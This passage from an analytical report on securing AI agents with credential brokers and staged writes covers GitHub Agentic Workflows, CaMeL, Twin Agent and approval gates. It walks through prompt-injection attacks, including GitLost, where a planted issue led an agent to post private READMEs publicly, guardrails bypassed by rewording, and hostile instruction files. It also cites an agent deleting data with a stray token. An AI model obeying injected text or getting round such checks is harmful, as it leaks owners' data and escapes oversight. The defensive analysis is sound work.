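GitHub's Agentic Workflows has been in public preview since 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A maintainer writes a file that describes a task in plain language and includes some settings, and a compiler turns it into a workflow for GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. GitHub suggests issue triage as one use, so the triage agent could run on Agentic Workflows.

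Actions was a risky place to put an agent. As GitHub's *Under the hood* explains, everything in a workflow normally shares one trust domain, with secrets in files and environment variables that every process can see. The engineers started from the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. They put it in a container of its own, surrounded by three trusted ones:

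- a firewall that controls which internet addresses the agent can reach
- a proxy that holds the key for calling the language model
- a gateway that starts the agent's tools and holds their credentials

GitHub's engineers say they wanted agents to have no access to secrets, but GitHub's rules allow some exceptions. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, forbids write credentials in the agent's environment but allows a read-only token. A maintainer can also let a workflow request short-lived tokens for cloud services such as AWS, and GitHub notes that this permission doesn't require the staging system that handles other writes. The cloud account's trust policy determines what such a token can do.

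Suppose issue 412 reports a crash. The triage agent reads it through a read-only tool, then asks to add the label "bug" and post a reply. A small server checks that each request has the right structure and appends it to a file, but can't contact GitHub. When the agent has finished, the workflow stores the file. A separate job called the executor, which has permission to write to issues, then downloads the file and filters the requests by type, number and content before making any calls.

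The maintainer sets the type filter. If it allows only labels and comments, the agent can't request a deletion or a new release. The maintainer also controls where each change goes. By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the workflow, and the broker takes the issue number from a source the agent can't influence, which avoids the confused deputy's mistake. The agent can choose a different issue only if the maintainer has explicitly allowed it.

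Each type has a limit per run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives defaults of one new issue, one comment and five labelling calls, though a few types, such as code scanning alerts, have no default limit. If a hostile issue persuades the agent to request 40 comments, the specification requires the executor to reject all of them instead of posting the first. But the limits apply to each run separately. An outsider who files 100 issues may start 100 runs that can each post one comment, so a busy public repository needs an overall limit too.

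The content filter removes text that looks like a credential and links to domains outside an allowed list. GitHub rates pattern-based credential detection as only moderately effective, because unfamiliar formats get through. Pattern matching also can't detect private source code in a reply. By default, a separate rule restricts what workflows with private data may send to public places. That rule would affect the triage agent, which reads private code and answers strangers, and the agent's maintainers might be tempted to switch the rule off.

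Before the executor starts, a language model with a security-focused prompt checks the agent's output for leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes this check as a separate job that can stop the workflow but can't write anything. Because the model reads the agent's output, an agent that has been manipulated might produce text that misleads the model too. If that happens, the fixed filters on type, number and content still apply.

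Staging becomes awkward when one write depends on another. For example, an agent may need to refer to an issue it has asked to open, but the issue has no number until the executor creates it. GitHub lets the agent use a temporary name, which the executor replaces with the real number. The agent can also make one request conditional on the success of another, so that a comment announcing a change appears only if the change went through. But if a later step fails, the earlier ones stay in place. And the agent can't try something, look at the result and adjust, which is how people fix most software.

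GitHub's design serves more of the premises than Anthropic's. Keeping secrets in other containers serves premise 1, and the firewall and separate write jobs serve premise 2. The fixed filters serve premise 3, since a maintainer sets them before the agent reads anything. The limits on type and number serve premise 4 if the maintainer chooses them well. Even with staging, a change can take effect before a person sees it, because one experimental output type merges code automatically once certain policy checks pass. For premise 5, the firewall, the gateway, the compiler, the container software and the operating system kernel all have to work correctly, and together they contain far more code than OpenSSH's 900-line monitor.

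### What brokering costs

A proxy turns each call into two network trips, one from the agent to the broker and one from the broker to the service. Hartman gives this delay as a reason to prefer Model B, where the agent calls the service directly once it has a token. But Model B has trips of its own, because the agent has to ask the broker, and the broker has to get the token from its issuer. If an agent makes n calls with each token, then, leaving aside the policy check,

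trips with Model A = 2n

trips with Model B = n + 2

For 100 calls, Model A needs 200 trips and Model B needs 102. For a single call, Model A needs two and Model B needs three. Model B is therefore faster only when each token is used several times, but narrow scope favours a new token for each action, as in Hartman's example of the agent that monitors cloud systems.

Separation doesn't have to make an agent slower overall. After Anthropic moved the harness out of the sandbox, the model could start work before a sandbox existed. The typical wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases fell by over 90%. These gains came from not starting a container first, so they don't measure the delay that the credential proxy adds. GitHub's staging adds one job to each workflow, which matters little for overnight maintenance but would be tiresome in a conversation.

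The broker can also fail. If it is down 0.1% of the time, agents can't work for 43 minutes a month. Hartman's comparison counts only Model A as a single point of failure, but with 60-second tokens, an agent under Model B would also have to stop within about a minute of the broker failing, because it couldn't get another token. Model B does avoid Model A's bottleneck at large scale, where all of the agents' traffic has to fit through the proxy.

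The work of supporting each service depends on what the proxy does. Hartman lists Model A's compatibility with any service as a strength, and the proxy's need to interpret every service's requests and responses as a weakness. A proxy that only attaches tokens needs to be configured with little more than where the token goes. To allow labels but refuse deletions, it has to determine what each request would do, and someone has to update it when the service changes. Anthropic's proxy for code uploads, for example, has to interpret the upload format to find out which branch an upload would change. An organisation with thirty services may write careful rules for three of them and only attach tokens for the rest.

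GitHub's engineers stress that agents without secrets can be less useful, which they describe as a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's files, which are already on the machine that runs the workflow, alongside things the agent shouldn't see. Installing everything again inside the agent's container would duplicate work and require the firewall to allow more addresses. The engineers instead give the agent read-only access to the machine's files and hide selected folders behind empty ones. According to GitHub's current documentation, the agent can also write to the home and temporary folders. Many programs keep saved logins in the home folder, so whoever sets up the machine has to make sure that none are there.

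### Forcing traffic through the broker

All three forms fail if the agent can reach a service some other way. The agent at PocketOS called the hosting provider directly with a stray token, which would have worked even if the company had used a broker for its official tokens. A firewall that blocked direct calls from the agent's machine to the provider would have stopped the deletion, even though the agent had the token.

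Telling an agent to use the broker isn't enough, because a misled or overzealous agent may ignore the instruction. GitHub's engineers warn that agents have "a surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for completing their tasks. Hartman draws the same lesson from cloud access security brokers, products that control how a company's staff use online services. These brokers work less well when they rely on software on a user's device to send them its traffic than when the network blocks every other route.

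GitHub's firewall enforces this from outside the agent. The agent's container is on a private network, and the system redirects its web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. The setup program can change the redirection rules but drops that permission before starting the agent, so the agent doesn't inherit it. To use a tool, the agent has to go through the same proxy to the gateway, which supplies the credentials.

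Network rules only control where requests can go, so the agent can use anything it can reach. GitHub cautions that its proxy for the language model doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling it. Code that the agent downloads and runs could therefore use the organisation's model account without having the key. Similarly, a rule that allows requests to a domain allows them with any token. If the triage agent may contact the hosting service directly, perhaps to download files, a maintainer's forgotten token will work there too. The firewall should therefore block direct access to every service that the broker handles.

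This is a problem for CB4A because Hartman recommends blocking direct traffic between agents and brokered services, yet his first choice is Model B, in which the agent calls the service directly. A small program beside the agent, which Hartman also suggests, could resolve this by intercepting outgoing calls and forwarding only those that carry a token from the broker. As under Model A, each call would then pass through an extra component that the organisation must keep running.

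Hartman also advises comparing the services' own logs with the broker's. If a call appears in the hosting service's log but not in the broker's, somebody has bypassed the broker. This check detects a bypass only after it has happened, so it is a poor defence against a deletion that takes nine seconds. It may still be the best defence available on a shared development machine without containers, where Hartman concedes that network rules may not be feasible and where an agent may find credentials left by other programs.

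## Prompt injection when the agent holds no secret

Even if an organisation blocks every route around its broker and keeps every secret out of the agent's reach, an outsider can still file an issue that the agent has to read. The organisation's safety then depends on premise 4, that whatever the gate allows is acceptable even from a misled agent. In 2026, researchers disclosed one attack that took credentials from agents and another that took private data without accessing a credential.

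### Comment and Control, and GitLost

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a prompt injection attack he called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. These agents ran on GitHub Actions, where they had access to credentials and read text that outsiders could write. In the title of his own account, Guan describes the outcome as credential theft. Premise 1 failed here, and a proxy that kept the credentials elsewhere would have prevented the theft.

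In July, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the system with staged writes from the previous section. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in response, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma filed a public repository issue written to look like a routine request from a colleague. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the READMEs from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment.

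SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that no one had to approve the agent's actions. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), so no outside organisation lost data in it.

The leak exposed no credentials and required none that the agent lacked. Staging didn't prevent it either, because it took only one comment on the issue that had started the workflow, which GitHub's default limits allow.

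### Every step was permitted

| Step | Where the right came from |
|---|---|
| Read the public issue | Anyone may read it |
| Read the private repository | The workflow's owner had given it this access |
| Post one comment on the issue | The owner had enabled comments |

The agent was a confused deputy because it used its own access to the private repository to serve an outsider who had none. Tymshare's compiler failed in a similar way when it used its own write permission on a file that a user had named. In GitLost, the issue named the repositories, and the agent could read them because the workflow gave it permission.

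An access check based on the caller's identity would have had trouble catching this prompt injection, because the call to fetch the README did not show that an outsider had prompted it.

Capabilities would have stopped the leak if the broker had given the session a reference only to the public repository. That remedy suits Noma's workflow, which didn't need private code to answer an issue, but not the triage agent, whose job includes reading private code.

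### A vulnerability or a bad configuration?

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. The attacker needed no credentials, programming skill or access to the organisation. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Noma found that rewording the request got the model past them. Levi attributes the flaw to the lack of a strict boundary between the operator's instructions and untrusted data. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, he adds that the agent's permissions covered many repositories, while its input came from a public one where anyone could write.

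Others blame the configuration. Expert Insights describes an over-permissioned workflow combined with a guardrail that an attacker could talk around. Wing Security's *GitLost isn’t a bug but it is your problem* argues that the attacker exploited no software flaw and that replying to issues never required access to private repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* likewise stresses that the agent did only what it was authorised to do. (Noma and Wing both sell products for controlling agents, so neither is a disinterested party.)

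GitHub's documentation supports this second reading on one important point. A workflow's default token can't read other repositories, so an owner who wants an agent to read them has to supply a personal access token that covers them. Somebody therefore had to widen the agent's access before GitLost could work.

GitHub too seems to have treated this as a configuration issue. At the time of the disclosure, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the company hadn't answered questions from The Register or added a documentation warning that Noma had proposed. Forkast and Kiteworks later reported that it did update the documentation. Forkast adds that GitHub issued no security advisory and that the flaw has no CVE, the identifier given to publicly catalogued software flaws.

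For the workflow that Noma tested, treating the leak as a configuration problem is more useful, because removing one token prevents it permanently, whereas better guardrails would only have made it less likely. But if the triage agent leaked private code in the same way, none of its permissions would be excessive, because its job requires all of them.

Many writers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input to a website becomes part of a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the input separately. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* doubts the same remedy can work for agents, because people want an agent to act on what it reads. A triage agent that ignored every request in an issue would be useless. The designs described later in this section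 therefore restrict which model may read the issue and what actions can result.

### Private data, untrusted text and an outward channel

The programmer Simon Willison had named the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. His *GitHub MCP Exploited* lists its parts as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. He was commenting on a forerunner of GitLost, in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that an issue in a public repository could lead an agent with GitHub's own tools to reveal private information about its user.

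An outsider can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads untrusted text containing the outsider's instructions, has access to private data, and has an outward channel for sending that data. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, but each removal has a different drawback for the triage agent.

| What the organisation removes | What the triage agent can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
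|---|---|---|
| Private data | Check a bug report against private code | A stranger causes wrong labels or silly replies |
| Untrusted text | Read reports from strangers | The agent publishes private code by its own mistake |
| The outward channel | Answer the person who reported the bug | A stranger misleads the maintainers who read the agent's notes |

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that keeps untrusted text from the agent. It ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, and finally anonymous users or newcomers with no history. The workflow's owner sets a minimum rank, and the agent never sees anything below it. In public repositories, the default minimum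 is the rank for owners, members and collaborators.

The default filter would protect the triage agent, but it would also hide most of the issues the agent is supposed to triage. GitHub therefore tells owners of triage workflows to turn the filter off if they need everyone's content. Its older documentation for a similar filter listed issue triage as a safe case for doing so, provided the workflow had appropriate safety controls. GitLost shows how much depends on those controls. Reading strangers' issues is reasonably safe for an agent that can only label them, but not for one that can also read private code and reply in public.

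An organisation can also limit how much information the outward channel carries without closing it. If the triage agent may only choose one of ten labels, each choice can carry at most log₂10 bits, or about 3.3. A free-text reply could include an entire 2,000-character README, which takes up about 16,000 bits, but a single label can't reveal much of it.

The three conditions describe data theft. They don't cover an agent that deletes a branch or approves a bad change, because neither action requires private data or a way to send it out.

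### GitInject

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of outcomes, using agents that review code changes and triage issues automatically, without a maintainer approving each run. A GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent for this work, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's.

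GitInject runs real workflows, whereas earlier benchmarks simulated the tools that an agent calls. For each test, it creates a temporary repository, installs the workflow, plants the hostile text, triggers the event and deletes the repository afterwards. A program checks most outcomes from what changed on GitHub. It is harder to check automatically whether a review missed a planted flaw, so a language model judged those cases and the researchers reviewed its verdicts.

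Isbarov and colleagues compared live results for 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked, with the predictions of three simulators. AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, missed ten of the 14 and wrongly predicted that eight of the other 55 would work. The other two simulators missed all 14. They all missed routes because they didn't reproduce the files and credentials on a real build machine. AgentDojo's results are therefore less misleading for an agent whose credentials are elsewhere, although they are still a poor guide to a particular installation.

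The main tests covered eleven attack scenarios and five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Success depended heavily on how the hostile text reached the model. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 30 combinations of model and attack when the text arrived in an issue or the description of a proposed change, but in 14 of 18 when it arrived in a project's instruction file, which the harness loads as if the owner had written it.

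The proposed change could supply that file, so a stranger's text entered the prompt with the owner's authority. Newer models did better, and two of the nine completely resisted attacks through both channels. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's when the harness presents both the same way. Training a model to treat descriptions as untrusted doesn't fix a harness that labels a stranger's text as the owner's.

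They then tried several countermeasures on nine of the attacks and on five ordinary reviews.

| Countermeasure | Ordinary reviews completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the repository token on the build machine | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove instruction and documentation files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three of these | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
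| Accept contributions only from trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four of these | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Restricting the tools blocked every credential theft in the set, but five attacks still worked. In four, the agent's review failed to report a security flaw in the proposed change. The fifth ran up the bill for using the model. None of the five required a secret, so moving the credentials to a broker would not have stopped them.

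Isbarov and colleagues also tried making the reviews advisory, so that the agent could comment but not merge. This prevented automatic merging, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims, and a maintainer who relied on a manipulated review might merge the change by hand. The filter on authors stopped every attack in the set by refusing the service to outsiders. Many projects install such an agent to serve those outsiders.

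Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario only five times, and they calculate that an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate of up to 43%. The providers have also had time to change their products since learning of the flaws. The difference between the two channels is more dependable than the counts, because the researchers sent the same hostile text through both, and it usually failed in one and succeeded in the other.

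### Two models instead of one

If untrusted text is dangerous in a planner's prompt, a designer can separate the planner from that text as well as from the credentials. Willison proposed one way to do this, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. The planning model can request actions but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which can't request actions. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two models.

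Suppose a maintainer asks for a summary of issue 412 by email.

1. The controller gives the maintainer's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for issue 412. The controller fetches it and stores the text under the name X, and the planner learns only that X exists.
3. The planner asks for a summary of X.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary under the name Y.
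5. The planner asks the controller to email Y to the maintainer.
6. The controller puts the summary into the email and sends it.

Hu and colleagues express the pattern in the notation they use for planning first. With T for trusted material, U for untrusted text and I for the history of the task so far, the planner's next action A and the quarantined model's output u are

A = π_p(T, ∅, I_p)

u = π_q(T_q, U, I_q)

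The symbol ∅ again means that the planner receives no untrusted text. The planner receives only a name for u, not u itself. Even if a hostile issue completely takes over the quarantined model, it can't make the planner request a private repository.

As with planning first, the injected text can still affect what the summary says. It can do more harm if the planner uses a stored value as a destination. Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to send the summary to "the address given in the issue". The quarantined model extracts an address, the controller stores it as Z, and the planner asks for the summary, Y, to be sent to Z. The stranger who wrote the issue has then chosen the recipient, even though the planner chose the sequence of steps.

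### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from.

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter with no model in it, like SPA's, runs the program line by line.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a specified form.
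4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the values in the call with a security policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The labels carry over to anything computed from a value. If the interpreter makes z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

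readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A combined value has all the sources of its parts, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Suppose a triage program reads an issue, looks up the related private code, asks the quarantined model for a diagnosis and posts it as a reply.

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | A stranger | Everyone |
| Private code | The private repository | Maintainers |
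| Diagnosis | A stranger, the private repository | Maintainers |

The interpreter blocks the post because the public isn't among the diagnosis's permitted readers. It would block the GitLost leak for the same reason, without having to recognise the issue as hostile. It would also block a legitimate diagnosis that contained nothing sensitive, because the labels record where text came from, not what it reveals.

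Labels on values can miss information that the program's behaviour reveals. If the program replies only when the private code contains a certain function, a stranger learns something about that code from whether a reply appears, even if the reply is a standard thank-you. An interpreter can deal with this by also labelling everything that depends on a condition, but it will then refuse more calls.

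CaMeL's security depends on the interpreter, the labels and the policy. Someone has to write the policy, and one that lets everyone read private code wouldn't protect that code. With a suitable policy, the security guarantee doesn't depend on either model resisting manipulation.

In Hu and colleagues' test, described earlier, adding CaMeL halved task completion. The size of the drop varies with the model, since the planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data. CaMeL's developers report as their main result that it completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

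### Letting a few bits through

In a strict version of the dual-model pattern, the planner can't learn whether an issue is a crash report or a question. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), relaxes this restriction. Hu and colleagues group it with designs that let the quarantined model send the planner a restricted value, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The planner can then choose its next step based on that value. A hostile issue can produce the wrong value, but it can't insert an instruction, because none of the allowed values is an instruction. Kaer's fixed list of reasons for failure works the same way.

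FIDES also controls how labelled data may move. GitHub Next names it as a similar approach to GitHub's own, which gives each agent and each resource two sets of tags. The secrecy set S records which private places data came from, and the integrity set I records how trustworthy it is. For an agent a and a resource d,

a may read d if S(d) ⊆ S(a) and I(a) ⊆ I(d)

a may write to d if S(a) ⊆ S(d) and I(d) ⊆ I(a)

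To read a private repository, the triage agent must have that repository's tag in S(a). A public issue has no secrecy tags, so S(a) is no longer a subset of S(d) and the agent may not write to it. This rule would have stopped GitLost. But when GitHub Next described the system, before GitLost was disclosed, GitHub enforced only the integrity half and tracked secrecy without acting on it. GitHub Next warned that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". GitHub's current documentation includes the default rule on private data described in the previous section.

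GitHub's rules put the secrecy tag on the whole agent, whereas CaMeL labels each value. Under GitHub's rules, a triage agent with the tag for private code therefore couldn't post any public comment, even to thank someone for a report. CaMeL could post the thank-you because no private value went into it. GitHub's scheme is simpler and easier to add to an existing agent, since the agent doesn't have to write its plan as a program.

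### When the plan depends on the text

All of these designs work poorly on tasks where the untrusted text determines what to do. A maintainer who asks an agent to fix the bug in issue 412 hasn't said what the bug is. A planner that can't read the issue can't write a useful plan, and a fixed list of answers would need an entry for every possible bug.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. They added hostile instructions to the issues, telling the agent to write a secret code to a new file or to delete a file. An undefended agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97% of the hostile instructions. They also tested a strict pair of models, in which the quarantined model could send nothing to the planner. This pair carried out none of the hostile instructions and fixed none of the bugs.

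Their own design, Twin Agent, lets the quarantined side write short, free-form text. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and can't take privileged actions. A Safe Agent can run commands and change files but never sees the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and writes a hint of at most 100 characters, such as "The crash happens only when the settings file is empty." A program cuts off or blocks anything longer. A language model then checks the hint for signs of prompt injection, and the Safe Agent receives it with a reminder to treat it as background information, not a command.

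In the same notation, with H for the hint and b for the limit on its length,

H = π_e(T, U, I_s)

A = π_s(T, H, I_s), where length(H) ≤ b

Both formulas contain I_s, the Safe Agent's history. Because the Explore Agent has access to what the Safe Agent has already found, it only has to supply what is missing for the next step, often in one sentence, instead of summarising the whole issue each time.

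Hu and colleagues report that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long passages of text, while useful advice can be short. The approach relies on this difference, because a length limit should then block more attacks than useful advice.

| Test | System | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict pair of models | 0.0% | 0.0% |
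| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

On average, Twin Agent was almost as useful as the undefended agent. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on AgentDojo's tasks with the messaging service Slack, but rose in the other three groups. The test with customer records and finance had only 60 tasks, so the 3.3% attack success rate represents two successful attacks. In the debugging test, running two agents cost about twice as much as running one.

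### What a short hint can carry

The attacks in those tests weren't designed to beat Twin Agent, so Hu and colleagues built one that was. They optimised hints to mislead the Safe Agent and wrote bug reports that got the Explore Agent to pass the hints on. The Explore Agent forwarded the hostile hint every time. In effect, the attacker controlled it completely, and a designer should expect the same of any model that reads hostile text.

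The remaining defences were the hint limit, the injection detector and the Safe Agent's judgement. Hostile hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks. The Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of those, an attack success rate of 4.7% across all tasks. Hu and colleagues repeated these 11 tasks five times each and no attack succeeded again, so they attribute the original successes to randomness in the model's output.

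An attack that works only some of the time is still dangerous in a public repository, because an outsider can file more than one issue. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 62% of the time. The 55 clean repetitions suggest that the chance for a given report may be much lower, but Hu and colleagues accept that any success rate above zero is a security failure. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same rule to the same labels every time.

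The length limit also applies to each hint separately. Over 30 steps, hints of 100 characters can add up to 3,000 characters, which is longer than many bug reports. Hu and colleagues didn't develop an attack that adapts over several turns because it would have cost too much to run. They found that longer hints helped the Safe Agent with its work but also made attacks on it more successful. The right limit may change as models improve, since it depends on how much text it takes to mislead a model.

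Twin Agent also depends on correctly separating trusted from untrusted material. The debugging tests treated the issue as untrusted but let the Safe Agent read the repository and the output of its own commands. That is reasonable if maintainers have reviewed everything in the repository, but it would be unsafe for an agent that reviews strangers' code, because the hostile instruction files in GitInject arrived as part of the code under review.

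Limiting what the Safe Agent reads doesn't limit where it may send what it knows. A triage agent built this way could read private code for a good reason, then include too much of it in a public reply, even without a hostile hint. The organisation would still need a rule for outgoing data, such as CaMeL's list of permitted readers. That rule would hold back every reply that draws on private code, including harmless ones, so someone with the authority to release the code would have to approve each reply before it could go to the person who reported the bug.

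## Persuading the approver

A gate can be a maintainer who approves each reply before it goes out, a rule that allows only labels, or a language model that judges whether a request fits the task. Premise 3 requires the gate to decide on grounds that the agent can't steer. Whether it does depends on what the gate reads and who wrote that text.

### What each kind of gate reads

Suppose the triage agent also does cleanup and asks to delete a branch, a separate line of work in a repository. The request might reach the gate as a record with typed fields for the operation, the repository, the branch and the agent's identity. Each field accepts only one kind of value. The agent might add a sentence saying that the branch is no longer needed.

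The agent fills in most of the fields and writes the explanatory sentence, but if the executor acts on the fields, the agent can misdescribe the action only in the sentence. Entering a wrong branch name would make the executor delete that branch instead, so the field would still match the action. A false explanation doesn't change which branch the executor deletes, so it can mislead the approver.

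| Gate | What it reads | What the agent can influence | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Typed fields, sometimes with a history of past requests | Which action it requests | Treating a proper and an improper deletion alike |
| Language model | Whatever text the designer supplies | Any of that text that the agent wrote or selected | Believing a false claim, or seeing consent where there was none |
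| Person | A prompt on a screen, and anything they look up | The prompt's wording, if the agent writes it, and the number of prompts | Approving out of habit |

Rules also need someone to specify what each tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a gate where people set rules for plain categories, such as spending or deleting, and a model sorts tools into the categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation, rules that banned a category failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. The rules were fixed, but which tools they covered depended on how the model read the suppliers' descriptions.

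### The justification that doesn't count

CB4A's policy software must ignore the reasons an agent gives for a request and decide from the organisation's policy and the agent's past behaviour. The reasons go into the log so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Hartman lists persuasive justifications as a threat and rates the remaining risk as "none" if an implementation follows the specification.

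This is nearly right for automatic decisions. (An agent does help to write its own history, so one that gradually deleted more branches could make the next deletion look normal.) But CB4A doesn't make every decision automatically. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Requests | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, authorised in advance and typical of the agent | The policy software, in under 10 milliseconds |
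| 2 | Moderate risk, or unusual for the agent | A person who gets a notification, with refusal after five minutes by default |
| 3 | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also proves their identity with a security key or similar device |

At tier 2, CB4A shows the approver the agent's identity, the action, the scope and the justification. A person therefore reads the agent's reasons in exactly the cases that the software isn't allowed to decide alone. The security key at tier 3 prevents someone from impersonating the approver, but it doesn't help the approver judge the request.

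CB4A needs the upper tiers because rules that ignore purpose can't tell a proper deletion from an improper one. Two requests to delete the same branch can have identical fields, even if a maintainer asked for one and the agent came up with the other itself. A rule can check some relevant facts with the hosting service, such as whether the branch has already been merged, but not whether anyone wanted the deletion. The organisation can refuse all such requests, allow them all, or send them to a judge who considers purpose and might be persuaded.

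Anthropic's engineers faced this problem when they built a model-based gate for Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The engineers therefore let the gate read the user's messages too, and removed everything the agent had written except the calls.

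A gate may need to know the purpose of an action, but it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of it. Checking the user's instructions instead works well when a developer is typing them. It works less well for the triage agent, because its maintainers may have written their instructions months ago and the latest comment on issue 412 is from a stranger.

### Jing's test of a gate with no model in it

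The independent researcher Qishuai Jing measured the limits of fixed rules. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system in which a planner drafts actions and a gate applies a file of 17 rules to allow each action, refuse it or ask a person to approve it. An executor rechecks each approval before acting on it, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

Jing tested eight variants on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 faults, such as a missing policy file. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of disguised operations that the system permitted, excluding five operations that couldn't have run anyway.

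| Variant | Effective attack success | Openly dangerous operations wrongly allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that matches strings in commands | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full architecture and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

String matching performs poorly because the agent composes the command text and can word the same action in many ways, some of which the rules don't cover. This bears directly on premise 3. Jing's system also accepts typed requests, which avoid this problem. A variant that accepted only typed requests permitted 22.2% of the disguised operations, but only 18 of those operations could be expressed as typed requests.

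The sandbox accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It restricts which files a program can change, so the wording of a request matters much less. It also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks. Six of the 54 tasks failed because the gate's rules allowed work in a folder that the sandbox didn't let the agent change.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those (7.6%) took effect. The sandbox clearly helps, but the close match between the two rates is partly luck, because none of the five commands that the simulation predicted would succeed was among the five that did.

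Jing's headline figures also count an action as executed when the gate asks for a person's approval, as though the agent had approved its own request. This is sensible for an agent that runs unattended. An attentive person would have stopped some of those actions, so the figures for the gate are closer to a worst case.

The same convention affects Jing's comparison with models that had no gate, only a prompt telling them to seek approval before anything dangerous. Three models judged 150 cases five times each and permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One of them treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation. Because it never refused outright, it was counted as permitting 100% of them, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the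 model, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness.

These 150 cases were a separate sample, so the comparison with the gate is only approximate. The most cautious model permitted 53 of 59 disguised operations and held up one of 30 ordinary tasks. The full system with the sandbox permitted nine of 117 and refused six of 54. Sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference in security, but the exact ratio is not reliable.

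Jing also assumes that the agent can't change the gate, its rules or its log, which the sandbox must ensure. In a comparison run without the sandbox, two of the test commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file.

### Approving one exact action, once

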